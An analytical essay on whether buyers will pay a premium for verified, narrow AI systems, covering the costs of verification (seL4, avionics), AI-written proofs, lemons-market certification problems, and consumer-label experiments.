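Invented citations also continue to reach the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public list of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, of which 1,264 date from 2026. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), written when the count was just over 400, notes that most reported incidents involved consumer chatbots rather than commercial legal products. That doesn't establish a lower failure rate for the legal products, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with each kind of tool. In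 October 2026 a federal court examined filings whose author admitted taking claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

Law firms have few sources of better evidence. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that researchers publish evaluations of legal AI slowly while the products change quickly, and that the studies measure different things. For example, one counts the citations that general models invent, while another measures whether law professors prefer an AI's answers to their colleagues'. A buyer can't combine these results into a failure rate for one product on one job.

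### Where narrow systems do best

The most convincing narrow systems do work that looks quite different from answering a doctor's or lawyer's questions. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease, on 900 people with diabetes in ordinary clinics, in the trial that supported its authorisation. It detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, predicts quantities such as temperature and wind up to ten days ahead. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam and colleagues, 2023) reports that it was more accurate than Europe's leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures.

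IDx-DR and GraphCast each have a fixed task and stable inputs. IDx-DR receives photographs from a specified camera, and GraphCast receives the same types of measurements every time. Most importantly, people can check the results by having experts read the photographs or by waiting for the weather. Answers to clinical questions are harder to score. When two doctors in the OpenEvidence study rated the same pair of answers, their ratings were within one step of each other on a five-step scale only about three-quarters of the time.

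Neither study included a general model, so neither directly shows how much better the narrow system is than the product a buyer would otherwise choose. A language model probably could not forecast the weather well just by writing text, but it could run GraphCast, whose code and trained model are public. Similarly, a general model with access to a computer can download Stockfish, a free chess program that plays far better than any human, and copy its moves. A narrow system can therefore be the best at its job and still earn no premium, because customers can get its results through a general model.

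### Tools against agents

In an influential 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent AI writer Gwern Branwen argued that narrow, tool-like systems will lose this competition. He uses "tool" to mean a system that gives a person information or advice and leaves the decision to them, and "agent" to mean one that acts by itself. He was answering people who hoped developers could avoid the dangers of AI agents by building only tools.

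Branwen argues that having a person approve every action is slow and expensive, so a firm that lets its AI act will beat a firm that does not. In high-speed trading, for example, the price has moved before a person can read the AI's advice. Branwen also argues that agents become better at giving advice, because they can choose which data to collect, which calculation to run next and which experiment would be most informative. A developer who wants the best possible tool will therefore be tempted to give it these abilities, which would turn it into an agent.

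Suppose the customs broker pays staff $1.00 per declaration to approve what the AI has prepared. An agent that files declarations by itself saves that dollar but lets through some errors that staff would have caught. If each serious error costs the broker $20,000, the agent is the better choice as long as it adds fewer than one such error per 20,000 declarations. If each costs $200,000, the limit is one in 200,000. The economic argument for agents that file without staff approval is therefore strongest for work in which mistakes cost little or are easy to reverse.

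The NOHARM paper offers some evidence that when people and AI work together, the people can be the weak part. Wu and colleagues had 101 general doctors write treatment plans for six cases each, with and without AI. The doctors did better with AI, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone because they left out good recommendations that the AI had given them. The doctors also had good ideas that the AI had missed, and plans that combined everything would have beaten both the doctors and the AI. The experiment therefore supports removing careless reviewers more than it supports letting the AI decide alone.

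Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives the best-known alternative. Drexler expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, each with a limited job, that people and software combine as needed. One service might design a part, another might test it and a third might order the materials. On this view, customers can get most of what an agent offers without buying one system that pursues broad goals over long periods. A large firm could plausibly organise its work this way, but somebody has to connect the services, and general agents have become good at connecting them.

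Another reply is that even if agents outcompete tools everywhere, a verified narrow agent could still compete with a general one. Branwen's argument is about whether the AI or a person acts, but the assurance premium depends on how narrow and well tested the system is. A driverless taxi, for example, is an agent because it steers without a person's approval, but it only drives. Aguirre's Tool AI leaves room for such systems, since he objects mainly to combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system.

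The market so far has mostly developed as Branwen argued it would, and the leading companies now sell their general models as agents. Narrow systems still have a place because agents call on them, as in the chess example. But their sellers are in a weaker position, because the customer deals with the agent's developer, who can replace one narrow component with another. The evidence verifying a narrow system may also stop applying when an agent uses it. For example, a certificate for IDx-DR would mean little if an agent sent it photographs from the wrong camera.

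### What buyers pay for models

Developers sell access to language models by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word on average. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the price per token for a given level of capability has fallen roughly a thousandfold. A buyer whose task has stayed the same can get all of this saving, but a buyer who moves to each new leading model does not.

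An expensive narrow product can still be worth buying after such a fall, because the formula limits how many dollars more it can cost, not how many times more. Suppose the general model costs the broker 50 cents per declaration and the largest premium is $1.30, so the narrow system can charge up to $1.80. If the general model's price then falls a thousandfold, to a twentieth of a cent, the narrow system can still charge $1.30. That is about 2,600 times the general model's price, yet buying the narrow system is as sensible as before. Further price cuts hardly matter, because the general model is already almost free.

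Cheap models further reduce the premium that narrow products can charge by making extra checks cheap. If a second model costs one cent per declaration and catches half of the first model's remaining errors, the largest premium falls from $1.30 to 31 cents. Catalini and colleagues doubted that AI reviewers would catch errors missed by similar systems. Wu and colleagues found that having a different company's model review the advice worked better than having a model review its own, by 2.6 percentage points on average. That improvement is modest and well short of catching half the errors, but a second review costs very little to try. They also found that a weak final reviewer could make the advice worse.

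Demirer and colleagues also compare open models with closed ones. Developers publish open models, so any company can run them and sell access, while closed models are available only on their developers' terms. Open models are about 90% cheaper than closed models of comparable capability. If buyers cared only about price and measured capability, nearly all of them would switch to open models.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, find that closed models account for about 80% of tokens even though they cost about six times as much as open models. Those figures imply that closed models receive roughly 96% of the spending.

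Buyers also respond only moderately to price changes. Demirer and colleagues estimate a short-run price elasticity just above one. At an elasticity of 1.1, a 10% price cut raises usage by about 12%, so the seller's revenue rises by only about 1%. The response may be much larger over several years, as buyers have more time to test alternatives and rebuild their software.

### What the price gap reveals

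The sixfold gap shows that many buyers will pay well above the lowest price for AI, but what they are paying for is less clear.

Closed models may be better in ways that benchmarks miss. Two models with the same test score may differ in how well they follow long instructions or recover from a mistake halfway through a job. This is plausible because, in the medical studies, the ranking of the same kinds of product reversed when the questions and graders changed. Even a small difference in quality could justify the higher price. If a job costs 2 cents with an open model and 12 cents with a closed one, preventing one $100 mistake in every thousand jobs would cover the difference.

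Habit may also explain part of the gap. A firm that has spent months adjusting its instructions to one model has to repeat some of that work to switch. But both studies use data from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers reach many companies' models through a single connection. Switching there is unusually easy, so habit should explain less of the gap than it would among ordinary businesses.

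Buyers may also be paying for support, such as a contract with a large company that answers calls and keeps the service running. Or they may trust a well-known developer more than an unfamiliar company hosting an open model, especially with confidential documents. Trust is the explanation closest to an assurance premium, but it rests on reputation rather than evidence others can check. If reputation already satisfies most buyers, verified systems will be harder to sell, because buyers would be paying for proof of something they already believe.

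The gap in these data, whatever its size, doesn't show whether buyers would pay more for assurance or how much more, because both sides of the comparison are general models sold without it.

Comparing the prices of specialised products and general models does not isolate what buyers would pay for safer answers. A clinical tool also differs from a general model in its document library, page layout, brand and contract, and its price reflects the whole package. Some products are free to their users. TechTarget reports that investors valued OpenEvidence at $12 billion in early 2026, but the company gives its main product to doctors free and earns money from advertising. The valuation shows that doctors' attention is worth a great deal to advertisers, but it is very little evidence of what doctors would pay for a safer answer.

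To isolate the premium, a researcher would need to keep the product the same and change only the evidence. A seller could offer the same model to similar clinics at different prices, give only some of them an independent test report, and compare how many bought it. A researcher could also compare one product's price and sales before and after it received a certificate, provided the product itself had not changed. But some clinics might buy because a regulator or insurer required the certificate, and the researcher would have to separate them from clinics that wanted the evidence itself.

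## What verification costs

In the customs example, a broker that bears the whole loss from errors should pay at most $1.30 more per declaration for the verified narrow system. The seller has to pay for its evidence out of that premium, and the evidence can cost millions of dollars before the first sale.

### Where the money goes

A seller first needs a written specification. One rule for customs software might be that the declared value equals the invoice total plus freight, converted at that day's official exchange rate. Someone who knows customs law has to write many such rules and decide what happens when two conflict.

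The seller then has to produce a proof or run tests. The seller must test the narrow system on 300,000 customs declarations to support its claimed failure rate. If experts charge $5 to work out the right answer for each one, testing costs $1.5 million. The seller can reuse those answers to test the next version if customs rules haven't changed and the developers haven't tuned the system to those declarations.

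Next, an outside assessor examines the evidence. Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, has seven levels of rigour, EAL1 to EAL7. According to the seL4 project's guide to certification, formal models and proofs fall under only one of the standard's six classes of evidence. The others include testing and vulnerability assessment, so the assessor still has a lot to examine even if the proof is perfect.

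In aviation, accredited evaluators check the developer's evidence and aviation authorities oversee the evaluators, according to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019). Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* reports that certification came to cost the avionics maker Rockwell Collins more than product development, partly because of hurdles to approval in several countries.

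Every later change to the product can require some of this work again.

### The seL4 kernel

The seL4 microkernel has an unusually detailed public record of the work it took. Its developers finished the first proof in 2009. *Proof Statistics*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built seL4, lists 8,700 lines of C code, 200,000 lines of proof and about 25 person-years of work. The proof covers 7,500 of the lines of C and leaves out the code that starts the machine. It shows that the covered code does only what the specification allows, assuming that the hardware and the unproved code work correctly.

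Published costs range from about $230 to $700 per line because they cover different parts of the project. NICTA, the Australian research centre that employed the team, listed 2 person-years for design, 12 for verifying the kernel and 10 for building proof tools, plus a few months of coding and debugging (NICTA, 2009). It put the total cost at $6 million, or about $240,000 per person-year.

| What the figure includes | Person-years | Cost per line |
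|---|---|---|
| Whole project, including research and tools | 25 | about $700 |
| Design, coding and proof, without the tools | about 14 | under $400 |
| Proof of the kernel alone | 12 | under $350 |
| Estimate for the same team repeating the proof | 8 to 10 | about $230 |

*Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 team, gives the figure of under $400 per line. The other costs per line come from Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*. The two sources agree if the cost of the tools is excluded, since 14.2 person-years for 8,700 lines is about $390 per line at NICTA's rate.

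The team often compares these costs with a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for Common Criteria certification at EAL6, the second-highest level. Klein took the figure from a 2004 conference paper, while the blog post attributes it to Green Hills, which sold its own high-assurance microkernel. It covers design, coding, evaluation and certification (Heiser 2021, *Verification and seL4*). The closest seL4 figure is therefore the one under $400 per line, but that leaves out evaluation and certification. The comparison suggests that a full proof need not cost more than traditional high-assurance engineering, but it doesn't show that a certified seL4 would cost only $400 per line. The $1,000 figure is also an old industry estimate, and NICTA's presentation put the EAL6 cost of seL4 at $87 million, ten times what the rule gives.

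For a seller, the extra cost over ordinary software matters more than the total cost. Pistachio, a similar kernel with no assurance, cost a third to half as much per line as seL4. The difference is roughly $200 to $270 per line, or about $2 million for the whole kernel.

Narrowness helps keep the cost of verification down. Heiser (2026) explains in *seL4* that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so doubling the specification takes about four times the work. Splitting a system into independent parts can save much of the extra effort, but the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on one another.

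Changing verified software is expensive too. To prove that seL4 keeps one program's data secret from another, the team first had to remove some of the freedom that the specification left the kernel. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, report that changing the specification and repairing the existing proofs took about 18.5 person-months, before any work on the new proof. At NICTA's rate, that is about $370,000. Evidence can also become outdated when the product hasn't changed, as the team's calculation of seL4's longest possible response time did when the chip designer Arm stopped publishing the instruction timings it relied on.

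### Avionics software

Aviation authorities assess aircraft software under a standard called DO-178C. It has five levels, from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and Level E software has none to meet.

*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) describes how testing gets stricter with each level. Suppose a program reverses an aircraft's engines only if the wheels are on the ground, the wheels are spinning and the pilot has pulled a lever. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also produce both possible decisions, to reverse and not to reverse. At Level A, they must also show that each of the three conditions can change the decision by itself.

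*ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) puts the cost of Level A at about $100 per line and over $25 million per system, citing a trade article and a blog. The trade article, Aviation Today's *DO-178C*, gives a similar cost per line "in some cases" and attributes it to Real-Time Innovations, which has its own certified avionics software to promote. The blog gives a rate of work instead of a price, 3 to 12 lines per day at Level A, taken from a Rockwell Collins report on aircraft radios. The engineering firm Solcept found, in *What is the Development Effort?*, that this report relies on "industry established metrics" whose source is unknown.

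The familiar figure of $100 per line is therefore a rule of thumb, though probably of the right order of magnitude. If an engineer costs $800 a day and completes 3 to 12 lines a day, each line costs $67 to $267. One Level A flight-control program of about 170,000 lines took about 270,000 hours. At $100 an hour, that would be $27 million, or about $160 per line.

A company can't easily avoid this cost by starting with existing software. Solcept estimates that making existing software meet a safety standard takes almost as much effort as developing it to that standard from the start, because the safety requirements usually force a major redesign. Later modifications also come under the rules. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA, explains how to handle changes to software approved under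 older versions of the standard.

### Why volume decides whether it pays

To recover the cost of certification, a seller needs

tasks = cost of certification / premium per task

At a premium of $1.30 per declaration, it takes about 3.8 million declarations to recover the cost of a $5 million certification. That is how many 38 brokers would file in a year if each filed 100,000. This assumes that every customer pays the largest premium worth paying and that the narrow system costs no more to run than the general model.

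| Premium per task | Tasks to recover $5 million | Tasks to recover $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.30 (general model fails half as often) | 16.7 million | 1.7 million |
| $1.30 (original example) | 3.8 million | 385,000 |
| $17.50 (each failure costs $200,000) | 286,000 | 29,000 |

A certificate can pay for itself in a small market if failures are very expensive, or in a large market even if they cost less. It is least likely to pay for itself when few customers need the job done and mistakes cost little.

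The seller has to reach these totals before it needs the next certificate. If a $5 million certificate lasts two years, the seller needs 1.9 million declarations a year, but if a new version makes the certificate worthless after three months, it needs more than 15 million. Repeating only part of the work is much cheaper, but four reassessments a year at $500,000 each would still cost as much as the premium on 1.5 million declarations.

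This is a serious problem for products built on general models, because the developer may change the underlying model several times a year. The seller can keep using the old version for as long as the developer offers it, but competing products will improve in the meantime. Suppose a seller handles 2 million declarations a year and freezes its product for two years. It collects $2.6 million in premiums in the first year. If the general model's failure rate then halves, the premium falls to 30 cents and the second year brings in only $600,000. The total of $3.2 million doesn't cover the $5 million certificate.

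A seller can reduce the cost of repeated verification by basing its evidence on a part of the product that rarely changes. If a verified checker rejects every declaration whose totals don't add up, the seller can replace the model without proving that property again. Proofs can also make repeated checks cheaper. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) reports that Airbus replaced some tests of individual program parts with proofs, and that Dassault saved about a person-month on each software release.

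### AI that writes proofs

The seL4 proof cost so much mainly because people wrote almost all of it by hand. AI can now do much of this work. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on Iris, a library for proving that programs work correctly when several parts run at once and share memory. They deleted the human proof of each lemma, a small theorem used to prove larger ones, but kept its statement. Claude wrote a new proof without internet access, and the proof checker Coq either accepted it or returned an error message. Claude could retry up to 30 times.

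Claude proved all 4,257 lemmas in about 380 hours of model time, 79% of them on the first attempt. The hardest took 4.7 hours, while a human expert can spend hours or days on one difficult Iris lemma. Claude also proved all 217 lemmas about standard parts of the Rust programming language, and all 318 in a library where earlier AI systems had proved only about one in eight. Kan and colleagues reduced their costs by using a flat-rate subscription. Even at an assumed $50 per hour of model time, the main run would have cost $19,000, or about $4.50 per lemma.

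Other recent results are less complete, partly because they used weaker models or different methods. In one comparison in *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), which tests proofs about Rust systems software, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 87% to 92% of tasks, while an older proof-writing system using OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded on 20%. For seL4, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that a model small enough for a company to run on its own computers proved 51.67% of the theorems tested. The best earlier result was 27.06%, on a different sample. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes an seL4 theorem that language models failed to prove even after receiving the checker's error messages, although the human proof has only three steps.

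Some of these success rates may overstate how well AI would do on new software. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) warns that models may have seen public proofs during training. Kan and colleagues found that, apart from trivial cases, Claude's proofs differed from the originals. Claude also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean, another proof language, though Coq proofs of the same mathematics were already public. A memorised proof is still valid, but AI may succeed less often on a company's private code.

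If the 12 person-years spent verifying the seL4 kernel had cost nothing, the cost per line of code would have fallen from just under $400 to about $60. The real saving would have been smaller, because verification uncovered about 150 errors in the design and another 150 in the specification, and people would still have had to decide how to correct them.

Suppose the $5 million certification consists of $1 million for the specification, $3 million for the proof and $1 million for outside assessment. If proofs were free, certification would cost $2 million, and the seller would need 1.5 million declarations instead of 3.8 million. Rival sellers would get the same saving, which could push the premium down.

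### What stays expensive

Kan and colleagues gave Claude the statement of every lemma, so it never had to decide what was worth proving.

Heiser points out that nobody can prove that a specification has every property people expect, because those expectations are informal. The seL4 team narrowed the gap by proving that the specification protects data from unauthorised reading and changes. But the proof of secrecy doesn't cover timing, so one program could still leak a secret to another by varying how long an operation takes.

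A specification can also be wrong about the physical world. Attackers can flip bits in some memory chips by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells, a technique called Rowhammer. The seL4 proof assumes that memory keeps its contents, so it gives no protection against this attack.

AI can help write specifications, but checking them is harder than checking proofs. Dantas and colleagues warn that AI-written specifications may cover the obvious failures and miss others, which gives false assurance. They describe a test on nine aerospace and defence systems in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated written requirements for a verification tool. Together, the model and the tool reached the right verdict on 46.5% of the requirements. Newer models would probably do better, but someone would still have to check that the formal rules match what the customer meant.

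Some of this human work can serve many products. Klein notes that an assessor of a machine-checked proof has to examine only the specification, the properties it should have and the mathematical model of the programming language. Once assessors have validated that model, they can reuse it for other programs in the same language, but they can't reuse a judgement about what customs software should do when they assess hospital software.

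### Why neural networks resist proof

In ordinary software, an engineer can follow the logic from one instruction to the next. A neural network's behaviour comes from thousands or billions of numbers set by training, and few of them have a separate function that an engineer could check. Developers also tend to use networks for tasks whose rules they can't write down. A clinic can test IDx-DR against expert readings of retinal photographs, but nobody has the formal definition of diabetic eye disease, in terms of pixels, that they would need to prove it correct.

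Proof is possible when a network is small and its inputs have clear meanings. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) describes a method tested on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights, and took five numbers as input, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed. Because each neuron could be active or inactive, there were about 10^90 combinations, and the method had to rule out large groups of them at once. It proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. It also found a case where a network broke a rule it was meant to follow. Some proofs took more than a day.

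For larger networks, researchers usually prove only that tiny changes to a particular input won't change the answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add random noise to many copies of an image and take the network's most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no change below a certain size can alter it. The guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty, because the margin is estimated from a sample of noisy copies.

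One image classifier gave a correct and guaranteed answer for 49% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The guarantee covered changes as large as shifting one colour value in one pixel by half its range, or every colour value in the image by about a third of one step on a 255-step brightness scale. Carlini and colleagues raised the share to 71% in 2022, using networks with hundreds of millions of weights. The guarantee still does not cover fog, a different camera or an object the network has never seen.

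Researchers have also proved how accurate a whole network is, but only on toy problems. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) does this for 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models. The networks' only task was to pick the largest number from a short list.

A more practical approach is to prove properties of the ordinary software around the neural network. Klein describes a device that connects a terminal to one of two secret networks and must never pass information between them. It contains copies of Linux, each about a million lines long, and the analysis treats them as malicious. Only seL4 and a manager program of about 2,000 lines have to work correctly. Proving that the design keeps the networks apart took three to four weeks, though the team had not yet proved that the manager's code followed the design.

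A customs seller could replace Linux with a language model and then prove that the model can't read another client's files or submit a declaration that fails a fixed check, however badly it behaves. The proof couldn't show that the model had chosen the right tariff code for a smartwatch, which some officials might class as a watch and others as a communications device. To check that, the seller would still need experts and a large set of test cases.

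## Whether buyers can tell a safer system from a less safe one

A seller that has paid for tests or proofs earns a premium only if buyers can tell its product from a cheaper one with the same advertising. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof analyzed markets where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, using the example of used cars, where the seller knows whether a car is a "lemon", or a bad one, and the buyer doesn't.

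Suppose four companies sell narrow systems for customs declarations. Three have tested their systems thoroughly, which costs them 50 cents per declaration. The fourth hasn't tested its system, which makes serious errors as often as the general model does. All four advertise "verified accuracy".

A broker that bears the whole loss from errors would pay $1.30 more than the general model's price for a system it knew to be tested. Because it doesn't know which systems are tested, it has to check every declaration as carefully as before and loses the 50-cent saving on checking. A tested system is then worth only 80 cents more than the general model, and an untested one is worth a dollar less because it does less work and is no more reliable. Three of the four systems are tested, so the broker will offer at most the average, which is 35 cents above the general model's price.

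At 35 cents, the three careful companies can't recover the cost of testing, so they leave the market. Brokers then expect any system still on sale to be untested, so they buy the general model instead. Broker and seller together miss out on the 80 cents per declaration that a tested system could have gained them. With these figures, tested systems survive only if at least five in six sellers are careful.

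Some buyers can learn from experience how safe a system is. A broker that files 100,000 declarations a year would soon notice ten serious errors where it expected one, but a broker that files 1,000 would probably see none for several years with either kind of system. Other customers' reviews may not help the smaller broker. *IoT Market Dynamics* (Vetrivel et al., 2024), a study of internet-connected cameras, printers, speakers and watches, found no correlation between experts' ratings of the devices' security and privacy and customers' ratings in online shops.

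### What a certificate has to do

An outside assessor can help buyers identify safer systems by examining each system and certifying the safe ones. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) uses the rules of probability to show that a certificate is evidence of safety only if safe products are more likely to receive it than unsafe ones. The size of that difference determines how much more buyers will pay for a certified system.

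Suppose the assessor passes 95% of tested systems. The broker still checks everything and believes that three in four systems on the market are tested.

| Untested systems that also pass | Chance that a certified system is tested | Largest premium |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | $0.77 |
| 60% | 83% | $0.49 |
| 95% | 75% | $0.35 |

If 60% of untested systems pass, the premium is just under the 50 cents that testing costs, even before the assessor's fee. The certificate therefore has to be strict as well as honest for the premium to cover these costs.

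Assessors often have a reason to be lenient. When sellers pay for their own assessment, an assessor earns a fee by approving a product and risks losing a customer by rejecting it. Leniency hurts the assessor's reputation only later, if buyers notice it.

The standard may also cover a company's paperwork instead of its product's behaviour. An assessor might confirm that the company has a written testing policy and a manager responsible for it, without running the product. A careless company can write such a policy almost as easily as a careful one.

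Unknown or disreputable firms may also want the certificate most, because they can't reassure customers with a long record of good work. If the certificate is easy to get, it will attract the sellers that buyers most need to avoid.

### Trust seals on websites

Edelman found evidence of all this at TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices in the 2000s and let the sites display its seal. Sites paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year. It relied largely on applicants' descriptions of their own practices, and its rules did not limit how much email a site sent or what software it bundled with its downloads. After complaints in 2004, TRUSTe investigated a company called Gratis Internet and cleared it. New York's attorney general later exposed the company for selling the personal details of 7.2 million users, which its privacy policy prohibited. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003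 on and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically, to find out whether sites with the seal were safer. Its software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer and looked for spyware. In a sample of about half a million popular sites, 50 of the 924 (5.4%) with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms.

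TRUSTe's membership also got worse. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. This comparison assumes that sites' behaviour had not changed in the meantime. Edelman argues that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, and weaker firms could then profit from it while users were slow to notice.

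TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion that certified sites were worse than average. It replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to change something first. Both statements can be true without refuting Edelman, because they describe the application process and he measured how sites behaved. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board included Edelman, tested for behaviour that TRUSTe's rules never covered. But users who took the seal as a general sign of good conduct were still mistaken.

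A stricter competitor, BBBOnLine, did better. Only three of the 287 sites with its privacy seal were untrustworthy, although with so few sites the difference from the average could be chance. BBBOnLine examined applicants in detail, built up a backlog, and had issued 631 certificates when it stopped accepting new applicants.

Edelman also cites research on price-comparison websites in which merchants with seals charged more without losing customers. If AI companies do the same, the higher price won't prove that their customers are getting assurance, because sellers with a weak certificate can also charge a premium, at least for a time.

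### A proposed certificate for AI

AI companies have spent a decade writing principles, testing for bias and hiring safety teams, work that the industry calls responsible AI. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), which the Digital Trust Council published in July, argues that customers have not rewarded this work because they face Akerlof's problem and can't distinguish careful companies from those that copy their language. The paper adds that most evaluations test a model before release instead of measuring its effects in use, and that they check for harm but not for benefit.

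Companies could publish their own test results, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that this is risky, because a firm that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, rivals and people suing it a list of them. A competitor that keeps quiet about its weaknesses avoids this risk, and buyers cannot confirm what either firm publishes.

Investors also have difficulty telling safer systems from less safe ones. The paper cites a 2026 survey of 56 people working in venture capital, of whom 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially. Only 27% thought their firm had expertise in the subject, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small, and the 73% may be too high because investors who answer such a survey probably care more about the topic than most. The low figures for expertise are more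 believable, since investors have little reason to understate their own skill.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten existing standards, laws and tools, and judged that six gave the market no usable signal. One of the six was ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss scheme, got the top mark for signalling to the market.

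One proposed remedy is a new kind of certificate. Independent assessors would examine AI systems in use, measure benefits as well as risks, and give results that buyers can compare. The certificate would have several levels, like the LEED scheme for green buildings, and each higher level would require stronger evidence.

This would largely solve the paperwork problem, because a company could not reach the higher levels without showing good results in practice. But a customs broker needs to know how often a system makes serious errors, and might not be able to work that out from a grade that combines safety with social benefit. Evidence from use also takes time to collect, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

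The proposal is less convincing on assessors' incentives. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want assessors with no conflict of interest and regular checks that different assessors reach consistent results, but they don't say who would pay. If sellers choose and pay their own assessors, those assessors will face the same temptation as TRUSTe. The lowest level would also rely on evidence that many companies already produce, such as their own safety evaluations and incident records. Assessors would verify this evidence, but the company would have decided what to test and record.

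Weak firms would probably be certified at that lowest level, and a hurried buyer might notice the badge but not the level. Requiring every seller to take part would remove this problem, because buyers could then treat a missing certificate as a bad sign. SOC 2, an auditing standard for companies that handle other firms' data, became practically compulsory without a law because large customers began to demand the audit from suppliers. Papakonstantinou and colleagues hope for the same with AI, but concede that a certificate may change little if buyers keep choosing on price, convenience, speed or brand. The plan therefore needs some large buyers that already want assurance strongly enough to insist on it.

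### Experiments with labels

Experiments on AI labels have mostly measured trust, not price. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which a simple certification label made people trust an AI system more and say they were more likely to use it. Seeing a labelled system also made them trust an unlabelled one less, which would put pressure on sellers without a certificate. The first experiment had 128 participants, recruited through social media and direct messages.

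*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland and found that labels had a larger effect when the stakes were high, as the buyer's formula would predict. In interviews, it also found that labels could ease people's worries about privacy, but that worries about the AI's performance, which is what an assurance premium pays for, were harder to address.

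Greater trust may bring in customers without raising what each one pays. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents, found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to name a monthly price above zero. Among those who did, trust had no significant effect on the amount.

*Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI* (König, Wurster and Siewert, 2022) comes closer to measuring what buyers would pay for assurance. It used a choice experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between products that differ in price and features, and found that consumers would pay more for AI whose workings someone could explain to them. An explanation can help a user spot an error, but it isn't evidence of how often errors happen.

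In the other, *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a privacy label on AI services that use personal data. On average, they bid close to the theoretical optimum, and people who used the personalised service tended to bid too much. This is encouraging for sellers of assurance, but the label guaranteed that no data would leak. Real certificates only make a failure less likely, and buyers may pay much less for that.

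There is better price data on security labels for internet-connected household devices, which are part of the "Internet of Things" (IoT). In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) showed each of 3,000 British adults one of seven labels. Participants chose among three versions of a security camera, television, thermostat or wearable device, or refused all three. The versions differed in price, features and whether they carried the label.

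Participants would pay about as much for either of two labels listing good security and privacy features as for premium functions such as sharper video, except on televisions. A label showing the worst grade lowered what they would pay. The remaining labels were worth about 40% as much as premium functions on average, or roughly £19 for a camera costing about £120.

Some labels attracted buyers despite containing bad news. According to one label, the maker would soon stop supporting the device and would share the owner's data with other companies, yet this label doubled the odds that people would choose the device over one with no label. A mediocre grade of D, on a scale from A to G, also doubled the odds. Some participants may have treated any label as a sign of quality, and weak certificates can make money when buyers do this.

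Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues (2023), in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, gave participants a reason to answer truthfully. They studied 180 Americans in two stages, using devices with a suggested price of $60. In one task, participants made six choices between a device with no security updates, always discounted by $35, and one with automatic updates, whose discount fell in steps from $35 to $10. The researchers promised to honour one of these choices, picked at random, so anyone who exaggerated might get a worse deal. The devices did not exist, but participants learned this only afterwards.

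In the second stage, 50 people compared smart speakers that differed only in their labels. They would pay $33.63 more for the speaker with the most protective label than for one with no security information, a premium of 56%. All had said they were interested in buying such a speaker and had shown they understood the label, so ordinary shoppers would probably pay less. In the first stage, people who understood the terms offered to pay about $4 more than people who didn't.

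Participants thought a device that stored nothing online was safer than one that stored data online without names attached, but they would pay about $7.50 more for the second because they wanted the online storage. A narrow system that buyers consider safer is at the same disadvantage when the general model does more.

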